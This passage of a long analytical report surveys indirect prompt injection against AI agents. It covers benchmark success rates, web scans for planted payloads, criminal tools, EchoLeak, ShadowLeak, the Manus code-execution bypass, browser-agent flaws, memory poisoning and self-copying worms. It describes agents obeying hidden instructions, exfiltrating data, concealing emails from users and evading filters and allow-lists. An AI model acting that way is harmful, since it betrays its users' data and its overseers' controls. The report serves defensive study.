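| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news service, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces, and draws on 1,130 attacks that work in a wide range of cases. The outside partners make it more credible than a test Anthropic designed alone. Still, Anthropic helped design a test on which its models beat all the others, and a developer that knows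 a test well can prepare for it, even unintentionally.

The benchmark replaced an older one, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had nearly reached its limit. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's personal summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had an attack success rate of 0.1% on the older test after one attempt and close to zero after 100.

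OpenAI's own figures are narrower. The GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, has one section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks against connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Known attacks are the easiest kind to train against. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI reports a robustness score, in which higher is better, so readers can't compare it directly with an attack success rate. For Google, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, on which models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%.

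Success rates also vary with the tools an agent uses. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic had added no safeguards in either case. An organisation that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a desktop.

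Safeguards around the model also lower the success rate. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no injections succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Opus 4.8 had already reached zero across 129 scenarios with safeguards on and extended reasoning off, so the improvement is smaller than it appears. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of the web, zero in 129 would be consistent with a true rate of two or three per cent. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, and a real attacker would look for one that Anthropic hadn't thought of.

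### A hundred attempts at one per cent

A low success rate on one attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic has reported that an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques had a 1% success rate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as still a meaningful risk.

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.99, and all of 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

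1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each of *k* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1% per attempt, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 69 attempts.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The table shows the formula's results for published single-attempt rates for four Claude models, alongside what testers measured. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat.

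| Model and number of attempts | Rate on one attempt | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 15 attempts | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, 15 attempts | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards, 200 attempts | 17.8% | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and the gap is widest after many attempts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that half of all scenarios are immune and each attempt in the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only about 43% of scenarios, because repeating the attack doesn't help in the immune half. In the extreme case, attacks always succeed in one scenario in 100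 and never in the rest, so the success rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries.

Attempts may also not be independent in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who can see why one attempt failed can improve the next. Anthropic says that human security researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. Varying the text also helps, because repeating a failed wording can waste an attempt. With an average success rate of 52% per wording, the formula gives an 89% chance of at least one success in three independent tries, but Rahman and Kim calculated about 96% for three different paraphrases.

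If an attacker doesn't care which companies he hits, the average success rate matters most. If he sends one message to 10,000 companies whose assistants each have a 1% chance of obeying it, he can expect about 100 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

### Are newer models more resistant?

Anthropic's newer models are more resistant than its older ones on the same tests. The success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a browser without safeguards, the rate per attempt was 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8. In tests independent of Anthropic's own, Zhang and colleagues also found a fall, from 20.6% for Sonnet 4 to 11.1% for Sonnet 4.5. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and the published figures support his claim.

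Not all models have improved this way. GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5, at 20.0% against 20.8%, and Schneier quotes a finding that the other versions of GPT-5.6 are less robust than Sol. A newer or more capable model is therefore not automatically safer, and Anthropic's progress is probably due in part to deliberate work on the problem.

Less is known about how far the progress extends beyond the tests. The 1,130 attacks in the new benchmark existed before the testers ran them on Opus 5, so the 2.0% mainly measures how well general attacks work on that model. An attacker who spent a month targeting Opus 5 might do better. So might attacks that make false claims instead of giving orders, since models flag such claims less often, but nobody has published results for Opus 5 on the task-tampering benchmark. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt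 injection may never be fully solved.

The published comparisons only cover models released up to July 2026. At that point, an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. For a company choosing a model for its office assistant, the developer made more difference than a few months of progress.

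## Do real attackers use indirect prompt injection?

People plant instructions for AI systems on public websites, and some are plainly criminals. But most of the instructions researchers have found there are pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI crawlers away. Security companies have also found criminals selling tools for prompt injection by email. None of these findings includes a confirmed loss.

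### Four grades of evidence

When security companies report an attack "in the wild", they can mean several things, so it helps to sort the evidence into four grades.

1. **A demonstration.** A researcher attacks a test system, or a real product without harming its users. For example, Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a laboratory test from August 2026 on a single email summariser with no guards. Willison, in *The Summer of Johann*, rounds up one researcher's demonstrations against many products in 2025. These show that an attack is possible.
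2. **A payload in public.** Someone has put an injection where an AI system might read it. This shows interest, but the author may be joking, and perhaps no agent has ever opened the page.
3. **An attempt against a real target.** Someone who stands to gain has aimed an injection at a system in actual use.
4. **Confirmed damage.** A victim, a log or a payment record shows that a system obeyed the injection and that harm followed.

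Two well-known cases show why the grades matter. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, was a demonstration. The 2025 thefts through Salesloft's Drift chatbot did real damage, but the attackers used stolen access tokens instead of planted text. There is a separate record of attacks on software projects through their coding agents.

### Eight pages in a million

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) set out to count the payloads on the public web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

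Two reviewers sorted the 27,860 matches, judging similar ones in groups. More than half were false alarms, often tutorials or articles about prompt injection. They kept 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000. Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread, which seems strong given those rates.

They then added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. They found these additions by searching for injection phrases, so the additions make the sample more varied but can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

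In the Common Crawl part of the collection, the site's own operator, rather than an intruder, had placed about 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied, such as job postings, and only 2% were in comments and similar contributions. Across the combined collection, 54 templates covered 95% of the texts. The most common template is a request for the AI to return random numbers.

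About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Roughly half were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends before a page and a browser doesn't display. Others were in comments in the page's code or in text the same colour as the background.

Almost all the injections (99%) told the model outright to drop its task and do something else. That figure is weak evidence of how common subtler attacks are, because many of the search phrases were orders of this kind. The search would have missed false claims like those in Zhang and colleagues' tests, injections in images and most injections in other languages, so the count is a minimum.

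### What the authors wanted

Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections by apparent aim. One injection can have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers or endless repetition |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this text or reuse this profile |
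| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore earlier instructions and do some other task |
| Promote a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Much of the disruption may be self-defence, although the researchers class it as offensive. They identify crawlers and data scrapers as the main targets, and a site owner who makes a scraper collect random numbers may only want to keep it off the site. However, 157 of the disruptive injections went further, with commands such as deleting a database.

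Commercial uses can still hurt someone. An applicant who hides a line telling a hiring tool to recommend him cheats the employer and the other applicants, and the researchers found 48 injections of this type. Some employers also put injections in application forms to catch applicants who let an AI agent apply for them. None of these injections steals data, and attempts to extract data made up less than 0.1% of the collection.

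### Do the payloads work?

Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections, with each page in four formats, and asked for summaries. A person checked all 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 of them, or 1.6%. The researchers did not test the injections on complete agents.

The page's format strongly affected how often models followed the injected instructions. When the page arrived as plain text, models followed them in 3.9% of runs, and small models in 8%. With the page's code left in, the rate was 1.1%, perhaps because the code shows that the text was hidden. The rate was 0.2% when models received the server's whole raw response, partly because about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model. Commercial models such as GPT followed the instructions in five of 800 runs (0.6%). In six runs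 across the experiment, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

These low rates describe the crude texts that people have put online, not what a skilled attacker could achieve, and getting a summary in German is very different from stealing a file. But a payload can stay online for a long time before an AI system reads it. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection.

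### Google's scan and Forcepoint's ten payloads

Google also searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. It looked for known prompt injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and had people do a final check. It found pranks, guidance on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote businesses, and efforts to keep AI agents out. One site tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

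Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it published looks like a site owner's experiment. It also found commands to delete every file on a user's machine, but thought they were unlikely to work. It saw few signs that attackers were using the more advanced techniques researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many. Press coverage went well beyond these findings. AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", but Google's post reports no hijacked company agents.

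*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* gives a more alarming account of similar material. Its author, Sewani, works for Forcepoint, which sells security products, and ends the post by telling customers that Forcepoint blocks these pages. One of the ten payloads contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, including how to complete the payment. Another contains a command to delete files, apparently from a backup directory. The command could do damage only if an agent that can run commands read the page and obeyed.

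Several of the others don't look like serious attacks. One asks the AI to write a poem about corn, and another tells it to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. A third asks for a secret key but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest.

Sewani argues that the exact sum and steps in the PayPal payload show that it was ready for use in an attack. That may be so, but someone could write the same thing as a joke. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had already listed this payload, so the two reports are not independent sightings. The payload appears on two sites, and the PayPal account has the same name as one of them. A thief would normally use an account that was harder to trace. Sewani also writes that every attack ends with a real-world action, but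 names no agent that took one and no victim.

### Criminals enter the picture

The clearest early case of a criminal motive is a scam page that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. It sold "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 injections meant to persuade an AI ad checker to approve the page. The scammers had split and encoded the text in different ways, presumably so that at least one version would get past the filters. Because they were selling a product and trying to fool a particular kind of system, this is much closer to an attempt against a real target than the jokes are. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in use.

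In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two more campaigns. One used fake documentation for programmers that contained instructions for agents to make a payment, and the other imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the pages. The payments were only $1 to $5. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

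Zscaler also tried the trap on its own agent, in a sandbox with 26 models. This test can show whether such a page could work, but not whether anyone lost money. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the campaigns caused financial losses. But that claim comes from a summary labelled as AI-generated and includes no victim or amount, so it can't count as confirmation.

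Criminals have also begun to sell tools for indirect prompt injection. *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026 by Proofpoint, another security vendor, describes tools advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. They generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injections. A calendar may add one of these invitations before the recipient accepts it. In one example, the hidden text is an instruction to upload data to the attacker and then delete the prompt.

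Proofpoint calls these techniques experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs. An advertisement doesn't prove that anyone has bought the tool or used it successfully. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) relayed Proofpoint's findings in August. Neither that article nor Gibney's laboratory test from the same month documents a confirmed loss.

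### Rare, or just unseen?

One explanation for the lack of victims is that attackers don't yet gain enough from injection. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people still works so well. Google also thinks attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and notes that AI systems, even when compromised, used to be unreliable at carrying out malicious actions.

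A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 1,000 agents with money to spend read a page asking for $1 to $5, and 0.6% of them pay, the rate at which commercial models obeyed the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' test. The scammer would collect $6 to $30. A more skillfully written page could bring in far more. Both Google and Proofpoint expect attacks to increase as agents become more capable and more common.

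The other explanation is that attacks are common but nobody sees them. A web archive doesn't include private inboxes or company files, and it misses most social media. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send the archive's crawler a clean page.

Companies may miss attacks on their own systems too. If an injection makes the office assistant email a supplier list to a stranger, the mail log shows an ordinary message from the employee's account. To find the cause, the company would need a record of what the model had read before it sent the message. Underhill's article advises organisations to log where an agent's content comes from and what the agent does, but it is unclear how many do. Unit 42 says it has limited visibility into which techniques succeed, so it rates attacks by what the attacker wanted.

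The first explanation is more convincing for large thefts of money and for sabotage. Victims would notice a missing $5,000 or a deleted database, whatever the AI system logged. If such attacks often succeeded, some victims would probably have come forward, and the criminal forums would offer more than experimental tools.

The argument is much weaker for stolen data, because the owner still has the original and may never notice the copy. Payments of a few dollars could also go unnoticed. The published counts cover the open web, but the tools that Proofpoint found also target inboxes and calendars, which outside researchers can't inspect.

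## How does an attack cross from one system into another?

An attacker who can only email the accounts department can do much more if the AI assistant that reads the email can also open files, browse the web and remember things.

### Two meanings of "cross-domain"

Microsoft has called indirect prompt injection *cross-domain prompt injection*, usually shortened to XPIA. The domains are sources of text, such as a stranger's email and the user's own conversation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) instead expands the abbreviation as "Cross Prompt Injection Attempt".

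Incident responders, the people who investigate break-ins, use "cross-domain attack" in a different sense, to mean one in which an intruder moves between devices, user identities and cloud services, with or without AI. For example, an intruder might steal a password from a laptop, log in as the laptop's owner and copy the owner's files from the cloud.

Both kinds of attack fit the broader definition, in which input from one trust domain causes effects in another. A trust domain is a set of people, data and systems under one authority, such as a company's internal network. The input can be a sentence in an email or a request made with a stolen key.

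### Three conditions for data theft

In 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by finding private data and sending it out. This kind of theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

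The conditions apply only to theft. Even if an assistant cannot send data out, planted text can make it delete a file or give its user a false summary.

An inbox meets two of the conditions by itself, because it holds private correspondence and anyone can send mail to it. The outward channel can be harder to recognise. Email is an obvious one, but requesting a web page also sends information, because the address can contain text. If an assistant requests a page on the attacker's server and puts a bank balance in the address, the server's log records the balance.

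### Counting the paths

The office assistant reads five kinds of content that outsiders may have written: emails, calendar invitations, shared files, web pages and the results of connected tools. Suppose it has four outward actions, which are sending mail, editing shared files, requesting web pages and calling connected tools. Text from any source might trigger any action, so the number of paths is:

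5 sources × 4 actions = 20 paths

Now suppose the company connects a chat application where the assistant can both read and post messages. That adds one source and one action:

6 sources × 5 actions = 30 paths

One connection has added ten paths. Four lead from the new source to the old actions, five from the old sources to the new action, and one begins and ends in the chat application. A second connection of this kind would add twelve more. If the assistant could only read the chat, there would be 24 paths in total instead of 30.

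The number of paths rose by half, while the number of entry points rose only from five to six, so a company that counted only entry points might underestimate the change. The path count doesn't measure risk, because some paths lead only to a folder that no outsider can open, and the model may ignore the planted text. The count also leaves out longer routes, such as an email that causes the assistant to edit a file that a colleague's assistant reads the next day.

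People already connect agents to several systems. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a 2026 Menlo report in which 36% of consumers had given agents access to email, 33% to web browsers, 31% to messaging apps and 29% to cloud storage.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

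Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from Aim's account. The attacker could email an employee but could not log in to Copilot or ask it anything. Copilot could read the employee's mail and the files she had permission to open.

1. The attacker sent an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch injections. The email was worded like a request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it.
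2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about her work. Copilot's search retrieved the attacker's email together with internal material, which put the instructions and the private data in the same context.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and wrote an answer that included a web address with private data inside it. A filter normally removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. The attackers used another notation, which gives the address separately at the end of the text.
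4. The employee's browser sent the data out. A link would have needed a click, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image, which a browser requests as soon as it displays the answer. The browser would load images only from an approved list of domains, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

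The employee only asked a question. The planted text also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so at most she might have noticed a broken image.

Copilot couldn't send email on its own, but displaying its answer could send data out. A company that looked only at Copilot's tools might have overlooked this channel. The classifier, the link filter and the list of domains each blocked the obvious form of the attack but missed a variant.

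Microsoft began repairs by April 2025 and finished them in May. It made them on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the vulnerability on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data exfiltration from a production AI system. That claim is doubtful, because the earlier demonstration against Writer.com also used an image link to send out document content. EchoLeak was more elaborate and defeated several safeguards in a far more widely used product.

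Ratings of its severity also differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high. According to both records, an attacker needed no privileges and no action by the user. The scores measure severity, not how likely anyone was to exploit the flaw.

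### The same way out in other products

After the Copilot repair, *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, January 2026) relayed a similar case in Superhuman, an AI email product. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one message made the assistant send the attacker content from dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical information. Superhuman treated the report as a high-priority incident and fixed the flaw.

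Superhuman also had a list of domains it could load images from, including the one used by Google's document service. Google Forms uses the same domain and can store data sent in a page request, so the attacker only had to create a form. An approved list gives little protection if even one service on it will store or forward data for a stranger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can browse the web and, in this case, was connected to Gmail. A hidden passage in an email instructed it to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The request to that address came from the AI service's own computers, not the user's browser, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and laptops might have seen nothing. The researchers reported that the attack worked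 every time in repeated controlled tests.

### A breach without an injection

The Salesloft Drift breach of August 2025 also crossed from an AI product into other systems, but no model needed to read planted text. Drift, which Salesloft owned, is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own customers. The connections used OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password.

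According to Salesloft's account of the investigation, attackers got into its code repositories and then into Drift's cloud systems, where they stole these tokens. They used the tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts as though they were Drift, exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other services. Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. A few Google email accounts connected to Drift were also exposed. Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint were among the companies that disclosed breaches.

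The thieves needed the access that customers had given to the AI, but they didn't need the AI to read or send anything. A model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would therefore have made no difference, and Willison's three conditions would not have revealed the danger. For the office assistant, the company has to protect the stored tokens as well as the text that reaches the model.

Stealing a key can also be more useful to an attacker than manipulating a model, because the key works the same way every time until someone revokes it.

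### From an email to running code

An attack can also cross from a message into the computer an agent runs on. The security company Salt Labs showed this with Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail and run programs. TechRadar reports that the researchers first sent an email with a plain hidden instruction, but Manus identified it as malicious and warned the user.

Salt Labs investigated the warning and concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a security mechanism stopped it. The researchers therefore tried to disguise the text so that the mechanism wouldn't recognise it in time. They first used a common encoding, then JSFuck, a way of writing JavaScript with only a few different characters.

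Manus tried to decode the JSFuck text to display the email's contents. Decoding it ran the program inside on the server side, where the agent was working. Manus warned the user only after the code had run.

The test program was a single harmless JavaScript statement, so the researchers proved they could run code but didn't take anyone's data. A criminal's next steps would have depended on what the agent's computer could reach. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

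Checks that look for suspicious wording can miss an attack like this one. The dangerous instruction wasn't readable until Manus decoded it, and by then it was already running as a program.

### Agents in the browser

Browsers normally keep websites apart, so a page from one site can't read the user's mail on another. A browser agent can get around this separation because it can read a page in one tab and act in another, with the user already logged in to both.

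Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, found four injection techniques that could make the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser send out private Gmail data. The techniques imitated security checks, system instructions and requests from the user. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models respond to what a text sounds like as well as to its label.

In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that another browser extension could exploit. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that Claude waits for the user's click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but never checked whether the click was real. Another extension could fake a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act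 without asking.

Constantin groups this with three other July attacks and writes that all four have the same flaw. That is true only in the broad sense that an agent with valuable access accepts a request from the wrong party. But a fake click differs from a misleading sentence because a program can check whether a click is real. Manifold's attack also requires the user to have installed a malicious extension, which is much harder for an attacker to arrange than sending an email.

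Cybersecurity News' *Claude in Chrome Prompt Injection Steals Gmail Codes* (2026) describes an attack, reported in August, that needed only an email. A user who asks Claude to summarise recent mail may expose it to instructions that make it run JavaScript in the browser. The attacker can use this to steal the login codes that services send by email, and then take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai.

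This attack is cross-domain in both Microsoft's sense and the incident responders' sense, because it begins with planted text and continues with stolen identities on other services. Once the attacker has the Slack account, he no longer needs Claude, and closing the browser won't end his access. The report describes a vulnerability that researchers demonstrated, not a known series of thefts.

### From one session to the next

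An injection normally loses its effect when the session ends, because the next session starts with a new context. But an assistant with long-term memory can carry the attacker's text into later sessions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) gives an office example. A user asks an agent a harmless question about an outside document, and the agent stores a rule that an attacker has hidden in the document. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account to the guest list, which lets the attacker see the meeting details.

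The result can look like normal work. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent completes an expense summary correctly except for the recipient, which it changes from Northstar Travel to Harbor Clearing. The note that caused the change is no longer there, so someone who investigated only that session would find no outside text.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the attack into three steps. The assistant has to write the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it. If the researchers measure each step only among cases that passed the previous one, the chance of the whole attack is roughly:

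chance of writing × chance of retrieval × chance of use

Over many rounds, one language model proposed versions of the planted text and another explained why they had failed. This produced a template that an attacker could put into different documents with different false memories. Many systems retrieve memories that are close in meaning to the user's question, so the attacker could also phrase the false memory to resemble the requests they expected.

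The researchers tested memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as a false preference for uploading every exported file to a certain server. The table shows the results when the model controlled its own memory and the later request concerned a related subject.

| Model | Wrote the false memory | Retrieved it later | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
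| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The abstract highlights the rates in the last column, 60% to 89%, which leave out every attack that failed earlier. Multiplying the three columns gives about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, because it rarely wrote the memory in the first place, and about 79% for GPT-5.4. But when the researchers combined the steps, success ranged from 3% to 66% across the models, so multiplying the columns can overstate the risk.

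Combined success depended heavily on the subject of the later request, and was at most 5% when that subject was unrelated to the false memory. An attacker who plants a rule about exported files, for example, has to wait until the user exports something.

Memories about a user's tastes or beliefs were easier to plant, and GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of them. These high rates depend on the carefully developed template. A simpler attack, which put the false memory in an invented user review, succeeded against GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time.

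Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. On each site, 24 of them planted the memory. These results show that the problem exists in real products, but they can't be used to estimate how often an average attempt would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a memory set-up like Claude's or Gemini's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well in the table but much worse in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), where the attacker sent one email to a personal agent. An attack counted as a success only if it planted a memory, stayed hidden from the user and changed the agent's later behaviour. It succeeded in 71.4% of 56 cases with Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software,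 and in 87.5% with GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, another personal agent. The two studies used different attacks and kinds of memory, so their results don't contradict each other, but a low rate in one doesn't mean that the model is safe everywhere.

*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that an attacker plants through an email. It stays inactive until the user discusses a sensitive subject, and the attacker doesn't have to know when that will happen.

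### When the memory is already bad

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a malicious instruction gets into an agent's files. They created a workspace for a fictional software engineer and planted instructions in files of rules and preferences, some of which the agent loads every time it starts. They then gave the agent ordinary tasks, running each combination of model and attack ten times.

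| Model | Added code that reads a private key | Installed a vulnerable package | Recommended a chosen credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never added the code that exposed the key, but they usually installed the package, which looked like routine preparation. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, even though it accepted the instruction as legitimate. In one case, it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

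The percentages are rough because each is based on ten trials. Haiku added the key-reading code in 80% of trials in one batch and 60% in another under the same conditions. The rate rose from 60% to 100% when Gadgil and colleagues repeated the attack in a later session. The first session had left the malicious code in a project file, and they think its presence made the model less likely to treat the attack as suspicious the next time.

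A model that refused a planted instruction didn't necessarily remove it. When the researchers combined different attacks over several sessions, Opus followed the planted instructions in only 18.3% of the tests on average, the lowest rate of the four models. But both instructions were still in the files at the end of 93.3% of the sequences, the highest rate. Opus sometimes told the user about a suspicious rule and offered to delete it, but left it in place. If the user then switched to a cheaper model, that model could still follow the rule.

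Gadgil and colleagues started with the bad instructions already in place. Their early attempts to get agents to write those instructions through outside content did not easily succeed, whereas *Hidden in Memory* reports high writing rates. One possible explanation is that an assistant's store of facts about its user is made for frequent additions, while a coding agent may treat its instruction files as more privileged. The team also didn't develop their attempts into a full experiment, so a determined attacker might do better.

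Researchers have only recently begun to use standard tests for memory attacks. In a survey that ended in April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that span sessions. *MemHarmBench* and *MemoryDojo* (2026) now provide such benchmarks. In *MemoryDojo*, the attacker can add text to one item the agent reads in one session, and at least one more session must follow. The attacker can't change the user's requests or the memory system.

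An agent can form a false memory from a true statement. *Is it my preference?* (2026) examines agents that read posts by other people's agents. One agent's post truthfully describes what its user likes, and the agent that reads it stores this as a preference of its own user. Checking whether the post is true or who wrote it would not catch the error, because the agent reading it assigns a real preference to the wrong user.

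### From one agent to another

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Chu describes how an attacker who controls one agent in a company's chain could influence the rest, because the agents trust each other's messages. Attacks can also spread through shared memory. *Is it my preference?* cites research in which one member's poisoned entry affects a whole group. It also cites *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studies how poisoned material passes from one assistant to another.

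An attack becomes a worm if it also copies itself. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built one and named it Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. Their prompt made an email assistant include the same prompt in its replies. The next assistant stored the message, retrieved it when answering other mail and copied the prompt into those replies too. The researchers used the worm to send spam and to extract personal data. They ran it in a laboratory on their own email assistants, which used models including Gemini Pro and GPT-4, and didn't release it.

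If an infected assistant sends a worm's prompt to *n* other assistants and each passes it on with probability *p*, each infection leads to *n* × *p* new ones on average. The worm tends to spread if this number is above 1 and die out if it is below 1.

Commercial models obeyed 0.6% of the crude injections that Khodayari and colleagues took from the web. If each infected assistant wrote to 50 others, a worm with that success rate would cause only 0.3 new infections per infected assistant and would soon disappear. At 5%, it would cause 2.5 and could spread fast. Many companies' assistants can't send mail without approval, which would lower the success rate further. But a worm aimed at one popular product could succeed much more often than a random injection from the web.

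In a January 2026 paper, Nassi, Bruce Schneier and Oleg Brodt compared such attacks to malware, called them *promptware* and divided them into five stages. The table applies these stages to the office assistant and shows how far each has got with prompt injection, excluding attacks on software projects.

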